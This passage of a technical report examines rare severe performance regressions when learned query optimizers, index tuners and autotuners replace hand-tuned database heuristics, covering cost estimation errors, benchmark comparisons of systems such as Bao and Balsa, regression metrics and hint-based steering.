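# Guarding against rare severe regressions when learned controllers replace tuned heuristics

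## Tuned heuristics, learned controllers and what counts as a regression

Computer systems constantly make small operating decisions, such as what order to read data in, how much memory to give a task and which job to run next. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these decisions, called heuristics, by hand and adjusted them over years of use. Learned controllers make these decisions with models trained on data. Over the past decade, researchers have built them for databases, operating systems and networks.

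Many learned controllers beat the heuristics on average. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, list gains in tasks such as predicting disk delays and controlling network congestion. They also note that a learned congestion controller can suddenly stop using much of the available bandwidth and fail to recover. A regression occurs when a learned controller's decision performs worse than the existing heuristic or default setting (the baseline) would have. A severe regression is large enough to harm users by itself, such as a database query that runs 100 times slower.

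Much of the research on these failures and how to prevent them concerns databases. The same problem arises when an operator gives control of a running system to an AI agent, which is built on a language model and acts through tools such as a command line.

### How a database carries out a query

A database holds information in tables. A film database might have one table with a row for each film and columns for its title and year of release, and another table with a row for each appearance of an actor in a film. A query is a question about those tables, usually written in the language SQL, such as which actors appeared in films from 2000 to 2005 with a rating above 8.

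A database query specifies a result but not how to compute it. *Planner/Optimizer*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, explains that a system can execute one query in many different ways, all with the same results. Each way is a query plan, a sequence of operations, and the query optimizer picks which plan to run. Since every correct plan returns the same rows, a bad choice makes the query slower but doesn't change the answer.

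The simplest operation is to read a table from start to end. An index lets the system find particular rows without doing this. PostgreSQL's *Indexes* compares it to the index at the back of a book, where a reader finds a term in a sorted list and turns straight to the page. However, the system must update the index whenever the table changes, and using it isn't always faster, because fetching scattered rows takes longer per row than reading them in sequence. In the worked examples of PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN*, the optimizer chooses to read all of a 10,000-row table when a condition matches 7,000 rows, and uses the index when the condition matches only 100.

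Most nontrivial queries also match rows from different tables, which is called a join. A nested-loop join takes each row of the first table and searches the second for matching rows. A hash join loads one table's rows into a lookup structure in memory, then reads the other table once and checks each row against it. A merge join needs both tables in sorted order and reads through them together. Nested-loop joins are fast when the first table has few rows but very slow when it has many, because they repeat the work on the second table for every row of the first.

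Configuration settings, or "knobs", apply to the whole system. MySQL and PostgreSQL each have hundreds, according to *PLRTune* (2026), covering memory, execution, logging and the handling of simultaneous users. One PostgreSQL setting limits the memory available to each operation in a plan. *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015) raised this limit from a default in the megabytes to 2 gigabytes for its experiments, which improved performance considerably because more joins could run as hash joins in memory. Tuning by hand takes so long because the right value depends on the hardware, the queries and the other settings.

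### Why the estimates err

An optimizer can't time every plan before choosing one, so it predicts a cost for each. PostgreSQL assigns a cost of 1 unit to reading one disk page in sequence and 0.01 units to processing one row. Reading all of a table with 345 pages and 10,000 rows therefore has an estimated cost of 345 × 1.0 + 10,000 × 0.01 = 445 units.

The cost of a join depends heavily on how many rows the previous step produces. In one of PostgreSQL's examples, the first table supplies 10 rows at a cost of about 39, and each lookup in the second table costs 7.90, so a nested loop costs roughly 39 + 10 × 7.90 = 118. When the condition admits 100 rows, a nested loop would cost about 225 + 100 × 7.90 = 1,015, so the optimizer switches to a hash join at 710. If the optimizer estimates 10 rows but the first table supplies 10,000, the nested loop repeats its lookup 10,000 times. Those lookups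 cost about 79,000 units by the optimizer's own estimate, whereas a hash join would still have read each table once.

That is how a mistaken row count becomes a severe slowdown, and such mistakes are routine. The optimizer works from summary statistics, such as the most common values in a column and the number of distinct ones, which it draws from a sample of each table. For a join of tables T1 and T2 on columns x and y, PostgreSQL estimates

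rows = (rows in T1 × rows in T2) / max(distinct values of x, distinct values of y).

With 1,000 films and 20,000 cast entries that each refer to one of them, the formula correctly gives 20,000. It gives wrong results when its assumptions are false. PostgreSQL assumes that, apart from the most common values, all values in a column occur equally often; that conditions are independent; and that every value in the column with fewer distinct values has a match in the other column.

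The assumption that conditions are independent often fails. PostgreSQL's *Multivariate Statistics Examples* builds a table of 10,000 rows in which two columns hold identical values. A condition on either column selects 1% of the rows. For both conditions together, the optimizer multiplies 1% by 1% and estimates one row, but the actual number is 100. Real data has similar correlations. Every Accord is a Honda, so adding a condition on the make to one on the model excludes no rows. An engineer can correct the estimate by having the system collect statistics on a particular pair of columns, but there are too many combinations to cover them all. Correlations across tables are even harder to handle. For example, actors born in Paris are more likely to appear in French films, and none of the five database systems that Leis and colleagues tested could detect that kind of correlation.

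Their test used 113 queries on real film data, now known as the Join Order Benchmark. PostgreSQL's estimates were wrong by a factor of 10 or more in 16% of cases with one join, 32% with two and 52% with three. PostgreSQL also tended to underestimate the number of rows, which is dangerous because it makes nested loops look attractive. The optimizer would choose a nested loop estimated at 1,000,000 units of work over a hash join estimated at 1,000,001, accepting a huge risk for a negligible expected gain. When the researchers disabled nested loops that didn't use an index, all the queries that had timed out finished, and no query became slower.

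Bad estimates don't always produce bad plans, but they can make a few queries far slower, even without a learned component. About 65% of the queries took less than twice as long as they did with the true row counts, and 5.3% took more than 100 times as long. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization* (2019) found a similar concentration on the same benchmark, where 20 of the queries doubled the total running time.

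Years of tuning have also left errors that cancel each other out. When Leis and colleagues replaced PostgreSQL's faulty counts of distinct values with exact ones, it underestimated join sizes even more, because the faulty counts had happened to push the estimates up. Replacing one part of a tuned optimizer with a more accurate one can therefore make the optimizer less accurate overall.

### What the learned versions replace

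A learned optimizer usually keeps the outline of this procedure. *Eraser* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that generates candidate plans, uses a trained model to predict the cost of each, and runs the one with the lowest predicted cost. The model replaces the hand-written cost formula. Other designs keep more of the old optimizer. Some learn only the row counts and feed them to it, while others, such as Bao, steer it from outside. Tian (2025), writing from Microsoft in *Query Optimization in the Wild*, calls additions to an existing optimizer the "pacemaker approach" and full replacement the "heart transplant approach", and judges the pacemaker approach often more feasible in production.

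An autotuner replaces the administrator who adjusts the settings, or the written rules that *MCTuner* (2025) describes as distilled from administrators' experience and manuals. It tries a configuration, runs the workload, records the result and uses a model to pick the next trial. According to *WAter* (2026), even the best current systems need hundreds of trials. Whereas a learned optimizer's mistake on one query hurts that query, a changed memory setting affects every query on the machine and may speed up most while slowing others. *PerfGuard* (Ammerlaan, Antonius and colleagues, 2022) describes gains for some parts of a workload and regressions for others as typical of machine learning applied to computer systems.

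### A comparison with something that did not happen

Liao (2023) defines a performance regression in ordinary software engineering as a new version running the same features with slower responses or heavier resource use than the previous version. To check for one, testers can run both versions. For learned query optimizers, Weng and colleagues compare the plan the learned optimizer selected for a query with the plan the traditional optimizer would have selected. The query has regressed if the learned optimizer's plan has a higher cost.

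On a live system, a query's running time under the old optimizer is usually unknown because the query runs only once, under one plan. A user who waits 100 seconds can't tell whether the old optimizer would have taken one second or 200, and in the latter case the new plan is an improvement. Comparing a plan with the best possible one doesn't show whether it is a regression either. Leis and colleagues compared PostgreSQL with plans built from true row counts, but a learned optimizer could fall far short of that standard and still be no worse than the optimizer it replaced.

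Engineers can approximate the missing number in several ways. They can use the last run of the same query under the baseline, though the data may have changed since. They can rerun the old plan separately, but this takes computing capacity, and timings vary from run to run on a large shared cluster. Or they can use the optimizer's cost estimate for the plan that never ran. Automatic index tuners do this when they estimate what a query would cost if a new index existed. *AI Meets AI* (Ding, Das and colleagues, 2019) found that in a significant fraction of cases, an index predicted to help a query made it perform worse. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (2026) calls such regressions a serious problem for cloud providers that sell index tuning as an automated service.

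Even when both numbers are known, there are several ways to measure how bad a regression was. Suppose a lookup goes from 1 millisecond to 100, and a nightly report goes from three hours to six. The lookup is far worse by ratio, at 100 times against 2, but the report loses about 100,000 times as many seconds per run. If the lookup runs millions of times a day, it loses more time in total than the report. Harm to a user depends on what is waiting for the result. A user won't notice one lookup of 100 milliseconds, but a web page that makes 50 of them in a row takes five seconds to load.

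### Ten slow queries in ten thousand

In a workload of 10,000 queries that each take 1 second under the baseline, a learned optimizer might run 9,990 in 0.7 seconds each and the other 10 in 100 seconds each. Total time falls from 10,000 seconds to 6,993 + 1,000 = 7,993 seconds, a saving of about 20%, but ten users wait 100 times longer than before.

| Measure | Baseline | Learned optimizer |
|---|---|---|
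| Total time | 10,000 s | 7,993 s |
| Mean | 1.0 s | 0.8 s |
| Median | 1.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 99th percentile | 1.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 99.9th percentile | 1.0 s | 0.7 s |
| Slowest query | 1 s | 100 s |

Every line of the table except the last shows an improvement. The ten slow queries add a tenth of a second to the mean, but the gains on other queries outweigh this. The median is the time of the middle query, so it doesn't depend on how slow the ten were. The 99th percentile, a common measure of worst-case service, is the time within which 99% of queries finish, and the ten are among the 100 that take longer. They also fall just beyond the 99.9th percentile, because they are the slowest 0.1%.

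Percentiles can also miss regressions that are offset by improvements in other queries. Suppose ten queries took 100 seconds under the baseline, and the learned optimizer fixed all ten but slowed ten others to 100 seconds. The slow end of the two distributions would be identical, including the slowest query, even though ten users would each have a query that used to run acceptably and no longer did. Detecting this requires comparing each query's time with its own baseline time.

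Published evaluations deal with this unevenly. *RELOAD* (2026), which presents a learned optimizer, reports its running time over a whole workload relative to the traditional optimizer's. On the test portion of the Join Order Benchmark, it takes 0.64 times as long as PostgreSQL. The optimizer in the example would score 0.80 on that scale, a respectable result. *RELOAD* also counts regressions separately, and reports up to 2.4 times fewer than earlier learned optimizers. The count is useful, but it gives a query that slows by a tenth the same weight as one that slows a hundredfold. *HIRE* (2025) reports percentiles up to the 99.9th for learned indexes, which use a model to predict where a row lies. Response times rose gently towards the high percentiles for the conventional index but much more steeply for earlier learned ones, which often improve their average by putting off time-consuming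 maintenance.

Weng and colleagues keep losses and gains apart. Their total regression R adds up the extra cost of every query that got worse, and their total benefit B adds up the savings on the rest:

R = sum of (learned cost − baseline cost), over queries where the learned plan costs more

B = sum of (baseline cost − learned cost), over all other queries

In the example, R is 10 × 99 = 990 seconds and B is 9,990 × 0.3 = 2,997 seconds. Separating R from B makes the damage visible, but both are still totals in seconds, so one person's loss of 99 seconds is exactly offset by 330 people each saving 0.3 seconds, which they probably don't notice.

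### The double standard

A baseline can't be called safe if it runs one query in twenty more than 100 times slower than it could. Saxena and colleagues cite failures of other heuristics, such as operating systems that take up to half a second to allocate a large block of memory or leave processors idle while tasks wait. Yet practitioners hold learned policies to a stricter standard than hand-written ones, and the researchers compare this to how people demand more of driverless cars than of human drivers.

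Part of the explanation is how users behave. *Still Asking*, a retrospective by Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025) on their benchmark, observes that users rarely notice queries that become faster but quickly report those that slow down, so regressions can block a technique that clearly improves the average. Users have reason to react this way, because they plan around the performance they have. They rewrite the queries that the old optimizer handles badly, schedule slow reports overnight and set time limits around normal speeds. As a result, they have often already adapted to the old failures but are unprepared for new ones.

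There are also technical reasons for the stricter standard. An engineer can usually trace a bad traditional plan to a wrong row count and correct it. Tian says industry hesitates to adopt learned optimizers partly because models are hard to explain and debug, and partly because a model trained on past queries may cause regressions on new ones. Saxena and colleagues add that a hostile program could feed a learned policy inputs that cause it to make decisions that harm others.

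This defence makes the heuristics look somewhat better than they are. Leis and colleagues found that PostgreSQL estimated 3, 9, 128 or 310 rows for the same query, depending on the order of its tables and conditions, when the true figure was 2,600. Hand-written code can be inspected, which is useful, but it isn't always predictable. Traditional optimizers also cause regressions, which a Microsoft project page on index tuning describes as a major pain point.

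The more serious objection is that a ban on regressions keeps existing failures in place. Suppose the baseline has 30 queries that take 100 seconds, and a learned optimizer fixes all 30 but slows 10 others to 100 seconds. The number of very slow queries falls from 30 to 10, yet a rule against any regression would reject the change. Applied consistently, the rule would also stop most improvements to the hand-written optimizer. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a system that eliminated every possible regression would just be the traditional optimizer.

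It seems right to require more evidence for a learned controller than for the heuristic it replaces, but wrong to require perfection. The operator must also decide how much more a lost second should count than a saved one. Weng and colleagues represent this choice with a weight, λ. They score a safeguard by the change in regression plus λ times the benefit it gives up, and lower scores are better. Their experiments use λ = 0.8, which makes one second of regression count as much as 1.25 seconds of benefit. Over the 10,000 queries, switching the learned optimizer off removes 990 seconds of regression and forfeits 2,997 seconds of benefit, for a score of −990 + 0.8 × 2,997 = +1,408. By this measure it is better to leave the optimizer on, even though ten people have to wait. Switching it off scores better only when λ is below about 0.33, which means a lost second counts for more than three saved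 ones. An operator who hears about every slowdown but never about a speedup might well choose a λ that low.

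## Where learned optimizers and autotuners got worse, and why

In the hypothetical example above, a learned optimizer slowed ten queries in 10,000. In published tests of learned optimizers and automatic index tuners, the share of queries that got slower has ranged from about 6% to more than 80%, though most of these tests count slowdowns far smaller than a factor of 100. The figures come mainly from benchmarks, in which researchers run a fixed set of queries on a copy of a database. Less evidence comes from production systems, which outsiders can rarely observe.

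### Five learned optimizers against PostgreSQL

*Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?* (Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger, 2023) compared five learned optimizers with PostgreSQL under the same conditions. Neo and Balsa build whole plans themselves, using a neural network to predict how long each will take. LEON enumerates many possible plans and learns to rank them. Bao leaves the planning to PostgreSQL but tells it which types of join and table read to avoid. HybridQO gets several candidate plans from PostgreSQL and picks one.

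The 113 queries of the Join Order Benchmark are variations on 33 templates. Variants of a template join the same tables but filter the rows differently, for example by another release year, so training on one variant may teach a model a good plan for another. To measure how much this helps, the researchers split the queries into training and test sets in three ways, with three splits of each type. The easiest type tests the model on one variant of each template and trains it on the others. A random split is harder because it may leave some templates out of the training set. The hardest type puts all variants of a template in the same set, so the model is tested only on templates that were not in its training set. The researchers counted both the time each optimizer took to choose a plan and the time the plan took to run.

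On the easiest splits, PostgreSQL, Bao and HybridQO all ran the test queries in about 30 seconds, but Bao spent 8.5 seconds longer on planning, which made it 25% slower overall. HybridQO's plans saved 2.5 seconds and took 1.4 seconds to choose. Neo's plans ran for 93 seconds and Balsa's for 134. LEON's ran for 58 seconds, but LEON took 9.6 hours to choose them.

The harder splits produced more failures. Bao matched PostgreSQL on only one of the three hardest splits, while HybridQO matched it on all three. On one of those splits, three of Neo's test queries and 15 of Balsa's training and test queries hit the time limit. The researchers stopped those queries at the limit, so their full running times are unknown. On a second benchmark, built on Stack Exchange data, Neo, Balsa and LEON often timed out and Bao fell behind PostgreSQL. HybridQO beat PostgreSQL on that benchmark's easiest split,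 but some of its queries timed out on the random one.

PostgreSQL came out ahead in almost all the experiments, although some of its leads were not statistically significant. The experiments covered five research systems as they stood in 2023, and the conditions didn't suit all of them. Bao's designers had trained it on 2,500 generated queries, but here the researchers trained it only on the benchmark's own training queries. They also limited LEON's training time, and they had to use another team's version of Neo because Neo's code isn't public. Still, the two systems that left most of the planning to PostgreSQL came closest to matching it.

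Earlier papers also configured the baseline differently. Balsa and LEON switched off two of PostgreSQL's methods for reading tables, without explaining why. Lehmann and colleagues found that this made one query 5.5 times faster and another 2.4 times slower. Switching off the method that PostgreSQL uses to plan very large joins, as several papers did, made one query almost ten times slower. A learned optimizer can therefore appear to win partly because PostgreSQL was running with some of its methods switched off.

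### Newer comparisons

Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *JOB-COMPLEX* that the Join Order Benchmark is too easy. PostgreSQL's plans for it took 1.99 times as long in total as the best plans the researchers could find, which leaves a learned optimizer fairly little to gain. They adapted 30 of the queries to include features common in real use, such as joins on text columns, and PostgreSQL's plans then took 11 times as long as the best ones.

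The study also tested nine learned cost models, which predict how long a plan will take, by having each choose from about 200 ready-made plans per query. On the harder queries, the best two models chose plans that took about 8 times as long as the best available. The learned models had an advantage over PostgreSQL where its estimates were weakest. But the test covers only the choice between listed plans, and its totals don't show how many queries regressed.

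*RELOAD* counts two kinds of regressions on one of the hardest splits from Lehmann and colleagues, which has 26 test queries: queries on which an optimizer never caught up with PostgreSQL during training, and queries on which it was ahead at first but later fell behind. To measure normal variation, it ran PostgreSQL's plan for each query ten times, and it ignored differences of less than two standard deviations. It tested Bao, Balsa, LOGER, which limits the plans it considers, and LIMAO, which stores what it has learned to reuse when the workload changes.

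| Optimizer | Never caught up | Fell behind later | Total out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| LOGER | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| LIMAO | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Balsa | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Balsa with *RELOAD* | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The best of these optimizers cut total running time by 36% but still regressed on about a third of the queries. Balsa's results also show that more training can cause regressions, since 12 of its 16 were on queries that it had once run faster than PostgreSQL. If an operator lets a model keep learning after testing and approving it, the test results may no longer apply.

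### Production systems and automatic indexing

Microsoft's SCOPE system runs hundreds of thousands of data-processing jobs a day. Ammerlaan and colleagues, who work on it, report regressions from four learned features: models that estimated row counts, models that estimated costs, models that chose how many machines should share a job, and a system that steered the query planner. They stress that even highly accurate models can cause severe regressions.

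Automatic indexing has a longer record in production. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* cites an earlier report that Microsoft's Azure SQL Database had to remove about 11% of the indexes it had created automatically, because they slowed queries. Virtual-DBA, a consultancy, describes a case in which an index added by Azure made writes more resource-intensive, because the database had to update it during every bulk insert. The affected queries used 108% more computing resources, although use across the whole workload rose by only 3.9%.

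Most commercial index tuners evaluate indexes using the query optimizer's cost estimates rather than a learned model. In *ML-Powered Index Tuning*, Siddiqui and Wu (2023) call the need to avoid regressions a major impediment to fully automating index tuning. They add that tuners which create and drop indexes as the workload changes had so far seen little commercial use. The record of automatic indexing is therefore mostly evidence about automated decisions based on poor predictions, whether or not those predictions came from a learned model.

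The most detailed data come from the same study that cites the 11% figure. Its researchers applied Microsoft's index tuner to 724 queries from four benchmarks and ten customers' workloads, and compared each query's plan before and after. They counted a regression when the query took at least 50% longer. In one test the tuner added all its recommended indexes for a query at once, and in another it added them one at a time. A third test compared different subsets of the recommended indexes, to imitate a database whose indexes are added and dropped over time. Most of the study's 1.2 million pairs of plans came from this third test.

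| Test | Regressions | Total time before | Total time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All indexes at once | 46 of 724 (6.4%) | 5.4 hours | 2.9 hours |
| One index at a time | 101 of 988 (10.2%) | 11.1 hours | 15.1 hours |
| Subsets of indexes | 86,966 of 1.17 million (7.4%) | 7,277 hours | 4,559 hours |

In the second test, one customer's workload slowed from 8.7 hours to 13.3 hours. This outweighed the time saved on the other 13 workloads, which together ran about a quarter faster. Much of the slowdown came from eight regressions, whose combined running time rose from about 8 minutes to 3.3 hours. A cloud provider that counted only how many customers' databases improved would have judged the tuner successful.

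### Training for the average

Ammerlaan and colleagues give three reasons for the regressions in SCOPE. The first is that training optimizes average performance. If a model's predictions are good for 9,990 queries and terrible for ten, correcting those ten may barely change its average error, so training may do little to improve them.

These rare errors do more harm because an optimizer runs whichever plan has the shortest predicted time. Suppose a model predicts the times of 199 plans almost perfectly, and all of them take at least 2 seconds. It predicts 1 second for the 200th plan, which actually takes 100. The optimizer runs that plan, even though the model is right about 99.5% of the plans. Searching through more plans gives the optimizer more chances to pick a plan with such an error.

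Wehrstein and colleagues' results fit this explanation. ZeroShot, one of the nine models, was typically off by a factor of 1.58 on the original benchmark and 1.60 on the harder queries. But the plans it chose went from 2.4 to 9.7 times as slow as the best available, a regression that an engineer monitoring only the typical error would have missed.

Optimizers that learn by trial and error also struggle to identify which choice made a plan slow. Balsa runs a plan and learns mainly from its total running time, but a plan may contain a dozen joins, and the total doesn't show which of them was the mistake. *RELOAD* cites this as the cause of many cases in which an optimizer did well on a query and then got worse, since training had not reliably reinforced the early choices that made the good plan fast.

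### Unseen queries and plans

A model can only learn from the examples it gets, and the splits by template showed Bao doing worse when the test queries joined tables in unfamiliar ways. The related second reason that Ammerlaan and colleagues give is that learned models lead the system to run new kinds of plan, whose performance nobody has measured. A hand-tuned optimizer mostly produces types of plan that engineers have watched for years, while a learned optimizer can move away from its own training data simply by choosing different plans.

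Regressions can also come from information missing from the model's inputs. Bao receives the estimated row counts and costs in a plan but not the names of the tables, which makes it easier to reuse when the database's structure changes. But Lehmann and colleagues point out that two different queries can give such a model identical inputs if their filters let through the same number of rows. If one query runs quickly and the other slowly, the model can't learn to tell them apart, however long it trains.

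An index tuner that handles one workload change well can do badly after a later one. *UTune* (2026) tested several index tuners on a workload that changed periodically. When a new query template appeared, a tuner called SWIRL kept its performance while the others got slower, but SWIRL did worst after a later change.

Hand-written rules fail in this way too. In *From Code Changes to Slowdowns*, Sun and Kan (2026) collected 668 regressions that programmers introduced into nine open-source databases. In one of them, a new planning heuristic in SQLite slowed a user's query from 1.3 seconds to more than an hour. The researchers replayed 22 of the regressions to see whether existing tests would catch them. Three benchmarks that developers use caught none, mainly because they lacked the kind of query that triggered the problem. Passing a benchmark without regressions therefore shows only that a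 learned optimizer handles the queries in that benchmark.

### When the data change

Distribution shift can also occur when the queries stay the same but the data change. To imitate a database that has doubled in size since the model's training, Lehmann and colleagues deleted half the films from the database, along with the rows in other tables that referred to them. They trained one set of Bao models on the smaller database and another on the full one, then compared the two on the full data.

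Bao took 8.4 seconds to run one query when trained on half the data and 0.35 seconds when trained on all of it, a 24-fold slowdown. Another query took 12.2 seconds instead of 2.7. On a third, one of the four models trained on half the data hit the time limit, and the other three chose plans that were 19 seconds slower. A few queries ran faster with the half-data models, by a factor of 1.9 at most. These figures compare two versions of Bao, so they measure the harm from outdated training and don't show how Bao compares with PostgreSQL.

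PostgreSQL gave Bao current row counts, but some were larger than any in its training data, and the model had never learned what they implied. Hand-written cost formulas handle this case better, because a formula that multiplies the number of rows by the cost per row gives a sensible estimate for a table of any size, provided the row count is right.

The remedy is to retrain the model, which is more practical for some systems than others. Training took about 2 hours for Bao and 40 to 85 hours for Balsa on the Join Order Benchmark. If the data changed every day, Balsa would always be out of date. In *UTune*'s periodic test, the index tuners usually lost performance when the workload changed, and the paper's own tuner recovered fastest. On another workload, the best older tuner regularly reconsidered its indexes and dropped those whose benefits it had overestimated.

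### Wrong cost estimates

Many automatic tuners make mistakes because the optimizer they rely on is wrong. Ammerlaan and colleagues used the optimizer's cost estimates to predict which SCOPE jobs would regress under a learned row-count model. They caught 53% of the regressions, but only 6% of the jobs they flagged regressed. Those figures imply that about 6% of all the jobs regressed, so flagging jobs at random would have worked just as well.

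In index tuning, a wrong estimate usually leads to a nested-loop join. A new index reduces the work needed for each lookup, so the optimizer favors a nested loop when it expects few lookups. In the study with 1.2 million pairs of plans, the researchers looked for structural changes that could explain the worst regressions. Of the 28 regressions they list by type, 23 involved a new, resource-intensive nested loop. In one customer's query, the optimizer expected a step to produce 52,900 rows, but it produced 4.4 million.

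In the remaining five regressions, the new plan no longer reduced the number of rows early. In three of them, the old plan had condensed a table by grouping its rows before joining it, and the new plan joined first. One query slowed from half a second to 49 seconds, processing 537 million rows where the optimizer had expected about 20,000. In the other two, the new plan no longer used a filter that had discarded unneeded rows.

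*SafeBound* (2022) offers more direct evidence that underestimates cause such regressions, because it changed only the optimizer's row estimates. With PostgreSQL's own estimates, adding indexes caused 259 regressions across several benchmarks, with an average slowdown of 3.3 times. With upper bounds instead, it caused 129, with an average slowdown of 1.7 times. *SafeBound* attributes remaining regressions to errors in the cost formulas.

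Since most of the serious index regressions had the same structure, the Microsoft researchers wrote a simple rule to detect it. The old plan has already run, so the system knows how many rows some of its steps really produced. For each input to a suspicious join, the rule calculates how far the optimizer underestimated the rows:

f = max(actual rows / estimated rows, 1)

It then corrects the cost of a nested loop, where f₁ and f₂ are the factors for the first and second inputs:

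corrected cost = cost of first input + f₁ × f₂ × (cost of second input + cost of the join itself)

For a hash or merge join, which reads the second input only once, the rule multiplies only the cost of the join itself. Suppose the estimated costs of the first input, the second input and the join are 10, 50 and 5 for a nested loop, and 10, 300 and 20 for a hash join. The nested loop has the lower estimated total, 65 against 330. If the first input has 100 times as many rows as expected, the corrected costs are 10 + 100 × 55 = 5,510 for the nested loop and 10 + 300 + 100 × 20 = 2,310 for the hash join, so the rule would now keep the old plan.

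The researchers compared this rule with three machine-learned detectors, each trained on 13 of the workloads and tested on the fourteenth. Two of the three detected no regressions in almost every case. They still scored well on accuracy, because a detector that never raises an alarm is right about 90% of the time when 10% of plans regress. On the Join Order Benchmark, accepting every recommended index cut total time by 33%. Following the third detector cut it by 40%, following the rule cut it by 53%, and a perfect detector would have cut it by 59%. On several other workloads, the third detector did worse than accepting every index.

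This comparison is somewhat biased toward the rule, because the researchers tested it on the same workloads where they had found the nested-loop pattern, while the learned detectors were tested on workloads absent from their training data. The rule also needs true row counts from a matching step in the old plan, so it can help when a tuner changes a query that has already run, but not when an optimizer plans a new one.

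### Components that interact badly

The third reason from SCOPE is that engineers separately train models that affect each other. A cost model may be trained on the old optimizer's row estimates, including their typical errors. If another team replaces those estimates with more accurate ones, the cost model receives inputs unlike its training data. Each model can pass its own tests while the two together choose worse plans than before.

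Index tuning provides measured examples, though its components aren't learned. Microsoft researchers studied a tuner that recommends new statistics along with new indexes, and the statistics alone can change the optimizer's plan. When the researchers added only the statistics, some workloads sped up and others slowed down considerably. In one case, a join produced 251,000 rows, but the optimizer estimated 4,600 with the old statistics and 1.8 million with the new ones. The higher estimate made filtering rows early look no longer worthwhile, so the optimizer dropped that step, and the query took three times as long.

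The tuner can also measure its improvement against the wrong baseline. In the query with 4.4 million unexpected rows, the new statistics alone would have led the optimizer to an even slower plan. The tuner compared its index with that plan, which no user had ever run, and correctly found an improvement. But the affected part of the query took 5.4 seconds, up from 1.9 seconds with the plan users actually had.

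### Settings that test well and then slow down

Configuration tuners avoid some of these problems because they run the workload and measure the result instead of relying on an estimate. But measurements can also be misleading, especially on cloud machines, whose speed varies. *TUNA* (2025) found that some cloud hardware components hardly vary, while others vary much more than on dedicated machines. A tuner that doesn't account for this variation takes longer to find good settings, and the settings it finds may perform unstably once deployed.

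Regressions arise partly because a tuner tries many configurations and keeps the one with the best result. If 300 configurations are equally good and repeated measurements typically vary by 5%, the one that measures best by chance will appear about 14% better than the rest, and the tuner will choose it. Once deployed, it will perform like the others, and if it is slightly worse than the default, the apparent gain will turn out to be a regression. A configuration can also be fast on the test machine but slow on others, for example because it relies heavily on a component whose speed varies.

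*TUNA* addresses this by varying how much testing it gives each configuration, detecting outliers, and using measurements of individual components to estimate how much of a result was noise. In experiments with six workloads on three systems, this made the tuned systems faster and more consistent. However, tuners already need hundreds of trials, and every repeated run takes time that could have gone to trying another configuration.

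## Hinting, in which the model steers the old optimizer

In the comparison by Lehmann and colleagues, the learned optimizers that came closest to PostgreSQL were the two that left most of the planning to it. One of them, Bao, uses hints, which are instructions that restrict or steer the existing optimizer, such as "do not use loop joins". A model picks the hints for each query, and the existing optimizer builds the plan.

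*Training-Free Query Optimization via LLM-Based Plan Similarity* (Vasilenko, Demin and Boorlakov, 2025) distinguishes replacing an optimizer, as Neo does, from guiding it. The PostgreSQL extension AQO guides the optimizer by correcting its row estimates. It records how many rows each step of a query produced and uses those figures when a similar query returns. In one mode, according to Postgres Pro's *aqo*, the extension hands a query back to the default planner if 50 attempts bring no improvement. Hinting also guides the optimizer, but it leaves the row estimates unchanged and removes some of the optimizer's options.

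### One hint, two queries

Administrators can set hints by hand, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of LLMs for Query Optimization* (2024) notes that choosing them is very complicated and that a wrong one can severely slow a query. *Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two queries from the Join Order Benchmark. In query 16b, PostgreSQL underestimates the size of some joins and wrongly picks a loop join, so disabling loop joins makes the query about 3 times faster. The same hint makes query 24b almost 50 times slower.

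No single hint set works for every query. When the Bao researchers applied each of theirs to a whole workload of 5,000 queries, the best one, which disabled loop joins, was still significantly slower than PostgreSQL without hints. Leis and colleagues disabled nested-loop joins without slowing any query, but they kept those that use an index, which Bao's hint also disables.

### How Bao chooses a plan

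Bao has 48 hint sets for PostgreSQL. Each allows at least one of the three join types and some of three ways to read a table: from start to end, through an index, or from the index alone. One hint set can allow everything, in which case the optimizer produces its usual plan.

When a query arrives, PostgreSQL plans it once under each hint set. Bao turns every plan into a tree of operations. Each operation has a list of numbers that gives its type, the optimizer's estimates of rows and cost, and optionally how much of the table is already in memory. A neural network scans the tree for small patterns, such as a pair of hash joins, and predicts the plan's running time. Bao then runs one of the plans and adds its actual time to the training data. In the tests, Bao retrained the network after every 100 queries, using the latest 2,000 records.

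If Bao always ran the plan with the shortest predicted time and the network overestimated the time of the best plan, Bao would never run that plan and never discover the mistake. *Applying Bao to distributed systems* (2021) notes that a system that never explores might have fewer regressions at first but could never recover from them. Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit. Bao chooses among hint sets like a gambler choosing among slot machines, who can learn which one pays best only by playing them.

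Bao's goal is to minimize regret, which for a query q is

R(q) = (time of the plan Bao chose − time of the fastest plan under any hint set)²

Because regret is squared, one plan that is 100 seconds too slow counts as much as 10,000 plans that are each 1 second too slow. Regret compares a plan with the best hinted plan, not with PostgreSQL's own, so it doesn't measure regression.

Bao uses Thompson sampling to balance trying new plans against using proven ones. This method draws the network's weights at random, with better-fitting weights more likely, instead of looking for the weights that best fit the records. Bao approximates this by training on a random resample of its records. From 2,000 records it draws 2,000 times with replacement, so some records appear more than once and others not at all. The chance that a particular record is missing is (1 − 1/2,000)^2,000, or about 37%. Bao therefore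 experiments mainly where it has little data. If only one record shows that a type of plan is slow, Bao may try it again after the next training, but if five records show it, the chance that all five are missing is below 1%.

Bao runs these experiments on live queries, so users have to wait when it tries a slow plan. If an administrator marks a query as critical, Bao periodically runs it under every hint set and retrains the network until it picks the fastest measured plan. This protects the query as long as the measurements remain valid, but Bao has to run the bad plans too. For query 24b, these would include one almost 50 times slower than normal.

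### Bao's results

Marcus and colleagues tested Bao on three workloads. IMDb has 5,000 queries on 7.2 GB of film data, with new types of query appearing over time. Stack has 5,000 queries on 100 GB of Stack Exchange posts, loaded a month at a time. Corp has 2,000 queries on 1 TB of data from an anonymous company, which reorganized a large table halfway through. Bao chose a plan for each query after training only on earlier queries.

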